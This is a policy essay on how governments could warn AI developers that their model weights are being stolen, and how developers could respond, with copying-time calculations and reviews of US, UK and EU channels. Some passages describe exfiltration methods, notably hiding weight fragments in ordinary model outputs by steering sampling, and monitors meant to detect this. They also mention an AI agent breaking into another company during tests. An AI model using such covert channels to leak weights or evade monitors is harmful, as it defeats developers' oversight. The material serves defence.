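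Moderna didn't reveal when the FBI first called, so the delay could have been anything up to about six months. There is also no public evidence that the hackers got in. But the case shows that the FBI was willing to talk to a company about an attacker's preparations. This may be the most valuable kind of warning for an AI developer, because the developer could tighten access to its weights before anyone had copied them. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since hackers scout many more companies than they break into.

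The agencies also issued public advisories. In July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused Cozy Bear, one of the groups that had broken into the DNC, of targeting vaccine research. The advisory included indicators that any laboratory could search for, whether or not it had a government contract.

But the American arrangement couldn't protect developers' files held by a European regulator. In December 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that hackers had accessed documents about their vaccine on a server at the European Medicines Agency, which was reviewing the vaccine. The agency had told the companies about the breach. AI developers face a similar risk if they give outside testers or governments access to unreleased models, and they should agree beforehand on how quickly those organisations must report a breach.

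The vaccine arrangement is an encouraging precedent for AI because it covered only a small number of companies and didn't need a new law. It also had advantages that AI might not share. The government was the companies' main early customer, everyone agreed on the aim, and the emergency was expected to end. No published comparison shows whether the help prevented any thefts.

### Nuclear licensees

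Nuclear operators have the strictest arrangement, because a company can't lawfully hold nuclear fuel or other dangerous radioactive material without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power plants and regulates many smaller users, such as hospitals with powerful radiation sources. Licensees must protect the material whether or not anyone is threatening it.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff with security clearances review reports from the intelligence agencies and the FBI. When they see a threat that licensees should know about, they send an advisory to the affected group or call a particular site through a 24-hour operations centre. Because the NRC also regulates these sites, it knows what each one holds and how it is guarded. It can therefore judge whether a vague report matters, which an FBI agent calling an AI developer usually couldn't do.

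The NRC can also share sensitive details with people who don't have a security clearance. Under US law, unclassified details of how licensees protect nuclear material can be treated as Safeguards Information. Recipients need a background check and a reason to know the information, and they can be penalised for revealing it without permission. Congress could create a similar category for the security of model weights. Officials might then be more comfortable releasing a detailed tear line, since the recipients would have a legal duty to protect it. The NSA still couldn't release an intercepted message to uncleared staff.

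In 2009 the NRC adopted a rule requiring nuclear power plants to have written procedures for handling a warning about an approaching aircraft. The procedures had to cover verifying that the warning was genuine, staying in contact with whoever sent it, and alerting people on and off the site. A plant has only minutes to respond to an aircraft, so it needs to know whom to call before a warning arrives. These were among the steps that went wrong at the DNC.

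A 2015 rule also set deadlines for power plants to report to their regulator. A plant had one hour to report a cyber attack that had harmed safety, security or emergency functions, and eight hours to report signs that someone was gathering intelligence for an attack. The second duty is unusual because most reporting rules apply only after something has gone wrong. It gives the regulator a chance to notice that the same person or group is scouting several plants.

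The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order licensees to act if an advisory isn't enough. It sent advisories to nuclear power plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in February 2002 it issued orders that made many of their recommendations binding. No US agency has a comparable general power to order an AI developer to move its weights offline.

It is unknown how often these advisories have prevented an attack, partly because attacks on nuclear plants are rare. The NRC stages mock assaults, which test how well a plant's guards respond but not whether a warning would arrive in time. The system is also expensive, and it suits an industry whose sites and equipment change slowly. An AI developer that adds a data centre every few months would find it hard to get each security change approved in advance.

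### How AI developers compare

The table compares these sectors with AI developers in the United States.

| Sector | Legal duty to protect the asset | Clearance | What the government can see of the network | Who bears the harm | Can the asset be replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Yes, through contracts, for sensitive military information | Many companies have it, but they can join the programme without it | Copies of affected systems after an incident, and some traffic if they use free services | The armed forces and the company | Engineers can change a stolen design, but it may take years |
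| Power companies | Yes, through mandatory standards for the main grid | Some staff | Border traffic, if the company has installed sensors | Customers | Mostly, though a large transformer can take more than a year |
| Telephone carriers | Limited and disputed | Some staff at large carriers | Little without the carrier's help | Customers, including officials | Equipment can be, but private calls can't be made private again |
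| Vaccine developers in 2020 | Mostly general laws and contract terms | Few | Weaknesses visible from the internet, if the company accepted scans | The company, and patients if an attack caused delays | The company keeps its data after a theft, but might not recover from sabotage |
| Nuclear licensees | Yes, as a condition of the licence | Some staff, and others can receive Safeguards Information | What inspectors see and what the licensee reports | People living nearby, as well as the company | Fuel can be, but contaminated land may be unusable for decades |
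| AI developers | No general federal duty for weights, and some state rules on safety and reporting | Some staff, with fewer facilities at newer companies | Little unless the developer shares its logs | The developer, and the public if a thief misuses the model | The developer keeps the original but can't recall the copy |

AI developers look most like the vaccine companies in number and most like the nuclear operators in who might be harmed. But they don't share a project with the government as the vaccine companies do, and they don't have the nuclear operators' legal duties. If an agency warns a developer that its weights are at risk, the developer can generally decide how much to spend on the response, even though people outside the company may be harmed if it spends too little.

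Mitch and colleagues note that Google already handles classified information, while newer developers may lack the facilities to do so. A programme that sent its best warnings only to cleared companies could therefore favour the largest developers and leave out a smaller one with an equally dangerous model.

AI developers that handle sensitive military information under a contract could join the defence programme without waiting for officials to extend such support to the whole industry. But they could have the same problem as the airlines, because the duty to report would cover only the system that holds the military's information and incidents that affect critical support such as airlift. If a developer kept the weights of its most capable model on a separate system and hackers copied them, the 72-hour rule might not apply, even if the armed forces were using that model.

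## Channels between governments and AI developers

US presidents Joe Biden, in October 2024, and Donald Trump, in June 2026, told the intelligence agencies to help AI developers protect their models. As of early December 2026, neither instruction seems to have produced a publicly known channel for telling a developer that someone is stealing its weights. Most of the bodies the government has set up or promised since 2025 deal with software flaws or with reports that developers send to the government. If the NSA discovered a theft, an FBI agent would probably still notify the developer by phone.

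### Biden's memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) required agencies to give AI developers "the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information necessary to keep their inventions secure", according to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). It also made spying on foreign competitors' operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority.

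The published text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) doesn't contain the fact sheet's instruction about timely information. The closest passage is a general policy of protecting AI companies from foreign spies and, "as necessary", giving them appropriate help. The instruction may be in the memorandum's classified annex, or the fact sheet may overstate the memorandum's contents. Either way, a developer could not look up which agency was supposed to warn it, or how quickly.

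The memorandum's published text did include some steps that could help an agency notice a theft. It gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at identifying foreign threats to AI companies, and 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise critical points in the AI supply chain. It also counted model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make a model much cheaper to recreate or use. An analyst who knows this is more likely to understand an intercepted message about a developer's storage servers. But the 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and it isn't publicly known how much of the work Trump's officials completed.

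NSM-25 also made the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, developers' main contact in government. If an agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would tell the developer. The published text did not name an equivalent contact to tell a developer that someone had stolen its model.

### Trump's replacement

Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 4(c) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The NSA would work through its AI Security Center, founded in 2023.

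The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres. They may also include technical support like that for defence contractors, which could mean the NSA's filter for malicious web addresses or the threat reports that the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center sends to its members. A developer might then get this help without a military contract, which would close one of the gaps in the existing programmes.

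The phrase "may include" leaves agencies a lot of freedom. They could run one exercise with one developer, share no intelligence, and still claim to have followed section 4(c). A developer could also decline to take part, and the memorandum gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

Section 4(c) assigns no role to the FBI or CISA, the agencies that usually warn hacking victims. Leaving them out could speed up a warning. In the hypothetical case of the Californian developer whose weights are being stolen at night, the NSA could call its own contact at the company instead of waiting for the FBI to request a tear line. But the agencies have to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so the FBI might call the same developer a day later with a vaguer account of the same theft. The developer could then waste hours working out whether it had suffered one intrusion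 or two.

The two presidents also seem to have given intelligence agencies different priorities. In the published text of NSPM-11, Trump tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States. Biden prioritised intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies. An agency following Trump's instruction might notice a theft when a foreign model suddenly improved, whereas one following Biden's would be watching the hackers and might catch them while they were transferring the weights. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which may retain Biden's priority.

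NSPM-11 also directs agencies, to the extent the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. This shouldn't stop an agency from phoning a developer with a warning, since that doesn't require a contract. But if a developer received warnings as part of a larger contract, an agency head would have to approve an exception to continue that arrangement.

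### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) in the two months since, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because agencies have reasons not to disclose which companies they protect and how. The government has also been secretive about related work. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in voluntary testing of AI models, but that its deputy director hadn't said which companies were participating. The same month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White House and AI companies were working on.

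A little evidence also suggests that any partnerships are not yet working well. In December, experts told the Financial Times that developers needed the government's classified knowledge, and Anthropic said that protecting the strongest models required public and private cooperation, according to Newsit. Both statements would be a little odd if the companies were already receiving everything that section 4(c) allows, but a company might also say such things to get more help.

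Of the existing bodies, the NSA's AI Security Center looks best placed to deliver a classified warning. It belongs to the agency most likely to have intercepted the thief's messages, and it works on AI security every day. The NSA's testing of models could also help, because its staff would get to know people at each developer and need a secure way to exchange sensitive files with them. But the developer's staff who arrange tests may have no authority over the machines that store weights, so someone would have to decide in advance who should receive a warning about theft instead.

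### Sharing flaws that AI finds

Much of the US government's new work with AI developers is about handling software flaws found by AI, not stolen weights. The strongest models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and someone has to check the findings and report them to the companies that can fix the software.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump ordered a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for reports of flaws found by AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department manage it together. They collect the reports, remove duplicates, check that the flaws are real, and pass them on through an existing disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University. Participation is voluntary. The order also calls for a voluntary framework for the government to deal with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis,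 *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

In July the White House said it would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A bank or power company could use the group to learn about a dangerous flaw before criminals do. Developers are included mainly because their models find the flaws.

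Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that companies use to transfer large files. Gold Eagle would tell the program's maker, which would write a fix that every user could install. If hackers had already used the flaw to copy an AI developer's weights, the developer would receive the fix like everyone else and have no particular reason to think it had been a victim. The fix would keep the hackers from using that flaw again, but wouldn't remove any other access they had already set up.

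Still, the two kinds of message can overlap. An agency that knew about the theft could ask Gold Eagle's operators to prioritize the flaw the hackers used, and could advise every recipient to search its logs for signs of its use. The developer might then discover the theft on its own, and the hackers would struggle to tell whether the government had known about them. This would help protect the agency's source, but checking the flaw and writing the fix could easily take longer than copying the weights.

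### Other bodies

CISA published an AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook in January 2025. It explains how AI companies can voluntarily send CISA information about incidents and flaws, and how CISA might use that information, including to warn others. A developer with a problem could use the playbook to decide what to include in its first message to CISA. The playbook is less useful when the government knows about a problem before the developer does.

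CISA is also in a weaker position than when it wrote the playbook. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that the remaining employees seemed less free than before to work with industry or coordinate across agencies. One anonymous source is limited evidence, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, also reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new task force.

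In July 2025 the Trump administration promised an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan. Seven months later a CISA official, Nick Andersen, called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre was meant to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so its members might include many hospitals and banks that use AI and only a handful of companies that develop frontier models. Most information of interest to a hospital, such as a trick for making a chatbot reveal patients' records, would not help a developer protect its weights.

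The Department of Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI councils are for discussions between government and infrastructure companies. They are a reasonable place to agree on how warnings should work, but the government would not call a council meeting to warn a single company about a theft.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share information with each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. If Google found a hacker's list of targets that included Anthropic, it could warn Anthropic without waiting for any government to declassify the information. But the Forum doesn't run an intelligence service, and its members may hesitate to tell rivals about their own break-ins.

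In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the draft principles call for "timely notification to any affected organizations". SAFE is mainly a response to AI agents that attack other companies during tests, as OpenAI's probably did to Hugging Face. A company whose agent had got into a developer's network could use SAFE to warn that developer, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to share a classified report with so many members.

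The table compares these channels for a warning to one developer, with an ordinary FBI notification at the end.

| Channel | Could it reach one company privately? | Could it work during a theft? | Could it carry classified details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Yes, most easily if the company is a partner | Possibly, but there is no public commitment on speed | Yes, to cleared staff |
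| CISA, using the playbook | Yes | Possibly, if each side knows whom to call | Not normally |
| AI-ISAC | Probably, once it exists | Depends on its staff and hours | Perhaps, if it has cleared members |
| Gold Eagle | Yes, but normally the maker of the flawed software | Only by chance | Not its purpose |
| July 2026 coordination group and ANCHOR-CI councils | Not as a group | Unlikely | Perhaps, in closed meetings |
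| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, from another member | Possibly | No |
| SAFE | Yes, under the draft principles | Unknown | Unlikely |
| FBI field office | Yes | Yes, once it has wording it can use | Yes, in person to cleared staff |

The old channel works about as well as any of the new ones. A partnership with the NSA might work better, but only for developers that have joined and have staff with security clearances who can be reached at night.

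### The task force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials and advisers, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders telling AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and a vice chair of the group, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. In November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

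Public accounts of this system describe developers warning the government, but they don't mention any promise that the government will warn developers promptly. Such a promise would be easy to add while Michael is building the system, because each developer will presumably have to choose someone to send reports, and the government could call that person or their deputy. The standards could also set a deadline for the agencies.

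Another advantage of the task force is that its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, who has the final say if the NSA refuses to release a tear line. If he told the agencies to treat any theft of frontier weights as urgent, which might take only a short letter, they could answer requests for tear lines within 24 hours without a new law.

### The distillation advisory

The clearest public case of the US government warning AI developers is about distillation. The White House issued a memo on the problem in April 2026, and on 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI followed it with a joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A, on large-scale distillation of American models by AI companies based in China.

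The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

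Much of the advisory explains how the companies avoided detection. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. If an AI developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Finally, they advised developers to compare findings with cloud providers and other AI companies, because a distiller may send only a small part of its traffic to each.

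This advice is useful, but some of it is hard to follow. A developer that suspects the wrong account will deliberately give worse answers to an honest customer, who may never learn why. Sharing information with competitors also raises antitrust concerns, which would grow if Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire.

China rejected the allegations as "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation was common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The agencies had already acknowledged that distillation is common, but they objected to companies using disguised accounts to get around restrictions. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used such claims as an excuse to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*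 (2026).

The public can't easily judge the evidence, because the advisory mostly states conclusions. Some of its dates also conflict. It alleges that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This may be only a drafting mistake and doesn't show that the main allegation is false. A developer that received the same claim privately could have asked which accounts and dates the agencies meant, then checked them against its own logs.

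Developers may already have known much of what was in the advisory. Anthropic first disclosed distillation attacks in February 2026, seven months before the advisory, and has since reported disrupting more attacks by seven laboratories based in China. Developers were also warning the authorities, so some of the government's information may have come from them. The advisory may have been most useful to cloud providers and smaller AI companies, which had seen less of this activity.

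The six companies could read the advisory as well. Anyone planning another campaign now knows to increase the usage of new accounts gradually and to check for altered answers. Revealing this is acceptable for distillation, because a developer can keep changing its defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of whether attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. The attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. OpenAI ran the test itself and it covers only one kind of distillation, but it shows how much a developer can improve its defences once it knows what attackers are trying.

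A public advisory would work much worse for a theft of weights. If the agencies published the address of the server receiving the weights, the thief could move to another server within minutes, but without the address the developer would have little to search for. The agencies could publish more once the theft was over, but by then the thief would have the weights. A confidential message to all the frontier developers, like the guidance that helped a telephone carrier find Salt Typhoon, would be a better compromise.

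### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns hacking victims, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that intercepts hackers' messages. In the United States, the NSA usually handles interception and the FBI usually warns victims. Because both British teams report to the same leadership, they should be able to settle disputes over the wording of a warning more quickly, though they still have to protect the source.

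The British government also has regular contact with frontier developers through its AI Security Institute, which tests their models. As with the NSA's testing, those contacts could help an official find the right person quickly. But the institute mostly studies what models can do, and Britain doesn't appear to have announced a dedicated channel for warnings about stolen weights. If GCHQ learned of a theft from a data centre in California, it would probably tell American agencies and leave them to call the company. The Americans might then need Britain's permission to pass on the details.

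The European Union regulates AI developers but has no intelligence agency of its own that intercepts hackers' messages. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office might learn of a theft from the developer, but it would rarely know about one before the developer did. Member states control their own intelligence services, so a warning to Mistral, a French developer, would more likely come from a French agency. An American developer with offices in several European countries might get a warning from any of them, or from none because each assumed that the US government would warn it.

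### Proposals for new channels

Developers have asked for direct channels to the intelligence agencies. In its March 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, Anthropic recommended both classified and unclassified channels between frontier developers and the agencies, along with faster security clearances. The NSA could then send its report straight to a cleared person at the company. This would be quick, but that person would have to decide how to explain the warning to colleagues who weren't cleared to read it.

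Hersman's proposed fusion centre for AI threat information would mainly help analysts recognise a theft from scattered evidence. For example, the FBI might have a list of files from a seized server, an ally might have named a suspicious hacking unit, and a security company might have found a new tool for copying very large files. None of these alone would justify a call to a developer, but someone who saw all three might call the same day.

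The centre would be less helpful when one agency already has good evidence. In the hypothetical Californian case, the NSA knows which company the hackers have broken into and what they are copying. The hackers would copy another 11 per cent of the weights with each night of discussion. The centre's experts could still study the case, but the FBI or NSA shouldn't have to wait for them before warning the company.

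Rosen and Covino's proposal for voluntary threat detection by the NSA would require more access to the developer's systems. If it worked like the power companies' sensors, it could catch a theft that neither the government nor the developer had otherwise noticed, but developers would also find it the hardest proposal to accept.

These proposals could all coexist, but the government should probably begin with the direct channel. It's the cheapest, and the other two would need something like it, since an expert at a fusion centre who recognises a theft, for example, still has to reach somebody at the company.

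Sceptics can point to the poor record of government clearinghouses. After the 2015 sharing act, the Department of Homeland Security ran a service that automatically exchanged indicators of compromise with companies and other agencies. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93 per cent from 2020 to 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The AI-ISAC's slow start is another reason to doubt a new centre would be ready when someone needed it.

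This is a strong objection to building another database or measuring success by the number of reports, but a weaker one to a channel for rare, specific warnings. CISA's ransomware warnings were often useful because an official had a specific reason to think an organisation was in trouble and called it. A channel for the few frontier developers might carry only one or two such warnings a year, and would be worth having even if it carried none in most years.

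A channel that people rarely use can stop working without anyone noticing, so the agencies should test it. An FBI or NSA duty officer could call each developer once a month at an unannounced hour and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend accounts and stop a transfer. The government could publish the typical time without naming companies or revealing intelligence. If reaching that person typically took 20 minutes, developers and agencies could reasonably move on to harder problems, such as declassification. A delay until the next morning would be a serious weakness, but one that is easy to fix.

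## What a developer can do with a warning

If a warning arrives before anyone has entered the developer's network, the developer can respond openly and take its time. If a thief is already copying the weights out of the network, the developer may have only hours to act, and it can't get the weights back once the copy is complete. The agency should therefore say how far it thinks the thief has got, even if it can't say how it knows.

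At any stage, the person who takes the call should verify the caller's identity through the agreed number. They should then stop the company's systems from deleting old logs, as many do automatically. RAND (2024) recommends recording every interaction with the weights in a log that can be added to but not edited, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence of what they did.

The response team also needs a way to communicate that the thief can't monitor. Enikos' *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, describes flaws that could have let outside security researchers read OpenAI employees' internal messages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used the company's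 internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Whether or not the allegations are true, an insider could use such a tool to look up the investigation into himself, so the team should keep its notes where the tool can't search.

### Five stages of a theft

The earliest useful warning is that hackers are targeting the developer but haven't got in. With no intruder to alert, the developer can fix the systems the hackers have been examining, replace any passwords they may have stolen, and brief the employees they are likely to approach. It can also give fewer people access to the weights. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make copies, although the experts it interviewed disagreed about how far developers need to restrict access. The developer should still search its logs for the agency's indicators of compromise, because the hackers may have got further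 than the agency realises.

An intruder with a foothold controls something inside the network, such as an employee's laptop, but hasn't reached the weights. The developer has to be careful not to act too visibly. If the intruder has stolen four passwords and the developer resets one, the intruder learns that someone is looking and can use the other three to create a new way in, erase evidence or steal whatever is within reach. In 2020 the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published a list of common mistakes in responding to intrusions, including blocking the intruder's servers or resetting passwords too early, and discussing the response on the compromised network.

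It is usually better to find as many of the intruder's routes as possible and then close them all at once. The Democratic National Committee took about four weeks to finish removing its hackers after CrowdStrike found them. A developer shouldn't leave someone near its weights for that long, but it could spend a day or two searching if it first blocked the path from the intruder's foothold to the weights. It could describe the block to staff as routine maintenance.

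Once the intruder can read the weights, the developer has little time for more searching. It should isolate the storage from any machine that can reach the internet, while letting the machines that serve customers keep running on the copies they already hold. Under Anthropic's two-person approval system, permission to use the weights expires automatically. A developer with such a system could stop granting requests and cancel existing permissions. After cutting off the intruder, the developer should use clean machines to replace credentials, because the intruder might otherwise capture the new ones.

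The team should also look for stray copies of the weights, since intruders often gather files in one place before sending them out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that developers log access, watch for exfiltration, and find and remove improperly stored data.

If copying is under way, the developer should cut outbound traffic from model storage at once, even if it doesn't know which account the thief is using. This will alert the thief, but waiting would let the thief copy more of the weights every hour. Disconnecting the machines from the network is better than switching them off, because some evidence exists only in a running computer's memory. If the agency can see the receiving server, it should confirm that the data has stopped arriving, in case the thief has a second route.

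Once the thief has finished copying the weights, the developer has less reason to hurry. It should be more discreet, though, because the thief may still be in its network, waiting for the next model. The team should go back to finding every route the thief could use before closing any of them. It also needs to learn which version of the model was stolen, and whether the thief took code and training methods that would help build a successor.

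### Whether the warning arrives in time

A warning stops the copying only if

warning delay + response time < copying time remaining

The copying time remaining is how long the thief still needs to finish copying the weights when the agency gets its first evidence. The agency mostly controls the warning delay, and the developer controls the response time. The developer can also lengthen the copying time by limiting how fast data leaves its network.

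A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. If the agency notices the theft just as copying begins but takes three days to warn the developer, and the developer takes another day to stop the transfer, the thief would already have the whole file at either of the two faster speeds and about 4 per cent of it at the slowest.

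Even if officials acted faster, a warning might still come too late to stop the faster thefts. The originating agency has 24 hours to answer even an urgent request for a tear line, and at 100 megabits per second the whole theft would be over by then. A developer that could stop such a transfer within 90 minutes would still need the warning within about 21 hours of its start.

In April 2026, Anthropic took ninety minutes to shut out contractors who were misusing an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the contractors had had access for several weeks. Halving the response time would have barely shortened that access. Cancelling one key is also much easier than finding a hidden transfer, so a developer shouldn't assume it could stop a theft of weights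 as quickly.

With four days between first evidence and response, the developer would need to keep the thief below about 23 megabits per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 345,600 seconds ≈ 23,000,000 bits per second

If the agency noticed only when half the file had gone, the limit would have to be under 12 megabits.

These figures are too optimistic if the thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. It adds that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous abilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts" that handle different inputs. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression makes theft more practical. The table shows the copying time for the one-terabyte model.

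| Outbound speed | Whole file | 4-bit version | A quarter of the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years |

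At 10 megabits per second, a four-day response would stop a thief from copying the whole file, but not from copying a quarter of a compressed version. The thief would first have to compress the weights inside the developer's network, which takes computing power and might attract attention. Even so, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of its file.

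### Limits on outbound traffic

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. These systems can block unusual traffic when they detect it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to steal the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. It also found that it had to learn where its data was going to set the limits, which would help anyone acting on a warning.

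Anthropic still listed limits on how fast data can leave its systems among its controls in August 2026, but it hasn't said what those limits are. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI, according to Newsit. Outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from either company would take. Each developer should at least tell the agencies its limits in confidence, so that officials arguing over a tear line know how many hours they have.

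The lowest speed in the table comes from RAND's example of a server where researchers can run any code on the weights but take out very little data. RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, across perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte. But an intruder who had hijacked all 50 accounts could take a quarter of the 4-bit version in two and a half months, so the developer needs to monitor the total output as well as each account's.

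The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. One difficulty is that a popular model produces a lot of legitimate traffic. For example, a hypothetical service that writes 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 0.4 terabytes. A limit that allowed this traffic would also let out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The developer therefore needs a tight limit on storage and research systems, and a different defence for the machines that answer customers.

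*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving the machines running the model match a request that came in. This would stop a machine from sending files directly to a stranger. A thief who controlled the machine could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by steering the model's random choices between words. The defence is to check whether the real model would have produced those answers.

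*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a way to run this check after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The method quickly caught the cruder attacks on four models. Some subtler attacks, which hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, went undetected for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to copy a terabyte, which is slow enough for a warning to be useful. But the same attack could leak a password in a few thousand tokens.

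Network limits do not stop an employee from carrying model weights out on a portable drive. A developer warned about an insider should therefore check who has entered its data centres and connected devices there, as well as its outbound traffic.

### Secrets that a company can replace

When hackers steal a password or key, the company can normally make the stolen copy useless. The signing key used in the 2023 theft of Microsoft customers' email worked only because Microsoft's servers trusted it. Microsoft had replaced the key by the end of June, about two weeks after the State Department reported the intrusion. Microsoft couldn't recover the emails the hackers had already read, but they could no longer use the key to read more. Microsoft replaced the key without ever establishing how the hackers had obtained it.

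Replacing a secret can be much slower if customers have to do part of the work. In 2011 hackers broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID tokens displayed changing login codes. Each token calculated its codes from a secret number, and RSA stored copies of those numbers. RSA disclosed the intrusion in March, and in June it confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It then offered many customers new tokens. This was expensive, and the old tokens remained a risk until customers replaced them. But each replacement made one stolen number useless.

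Model weights are different, because a stolen copy works whether or not anyone still trusts it. The developer can train a new model, but the stolen copy of the old one will keep working.

Earlier leaks show how hard it is to withdraw a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023 and which soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the model and could share it again. A spy agency would presumably keep its copy private, so the model wouldn't spread, but the copy would be harder to find.

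An intruder who reached the weights probably passed through systems that also held passwords and keys. The developer should replace all of these promptly, since the intruder could use them to access the next model.

### After the copy is complete

A late warning is still useful, mainly because it can help the developer protect models the thief hasn't stolen yet. The stolen model will become less valuable as better ones appear, but a thief who still has access can take its successor. The developer should close the route the thief used, move newer weights to storage the thief hasn't seen, and delay copying them to more data centres until it understands what went wrong. I would put this ahead of trying to track down the stolen file, because the developer controls its own network and can check whether the changes work.

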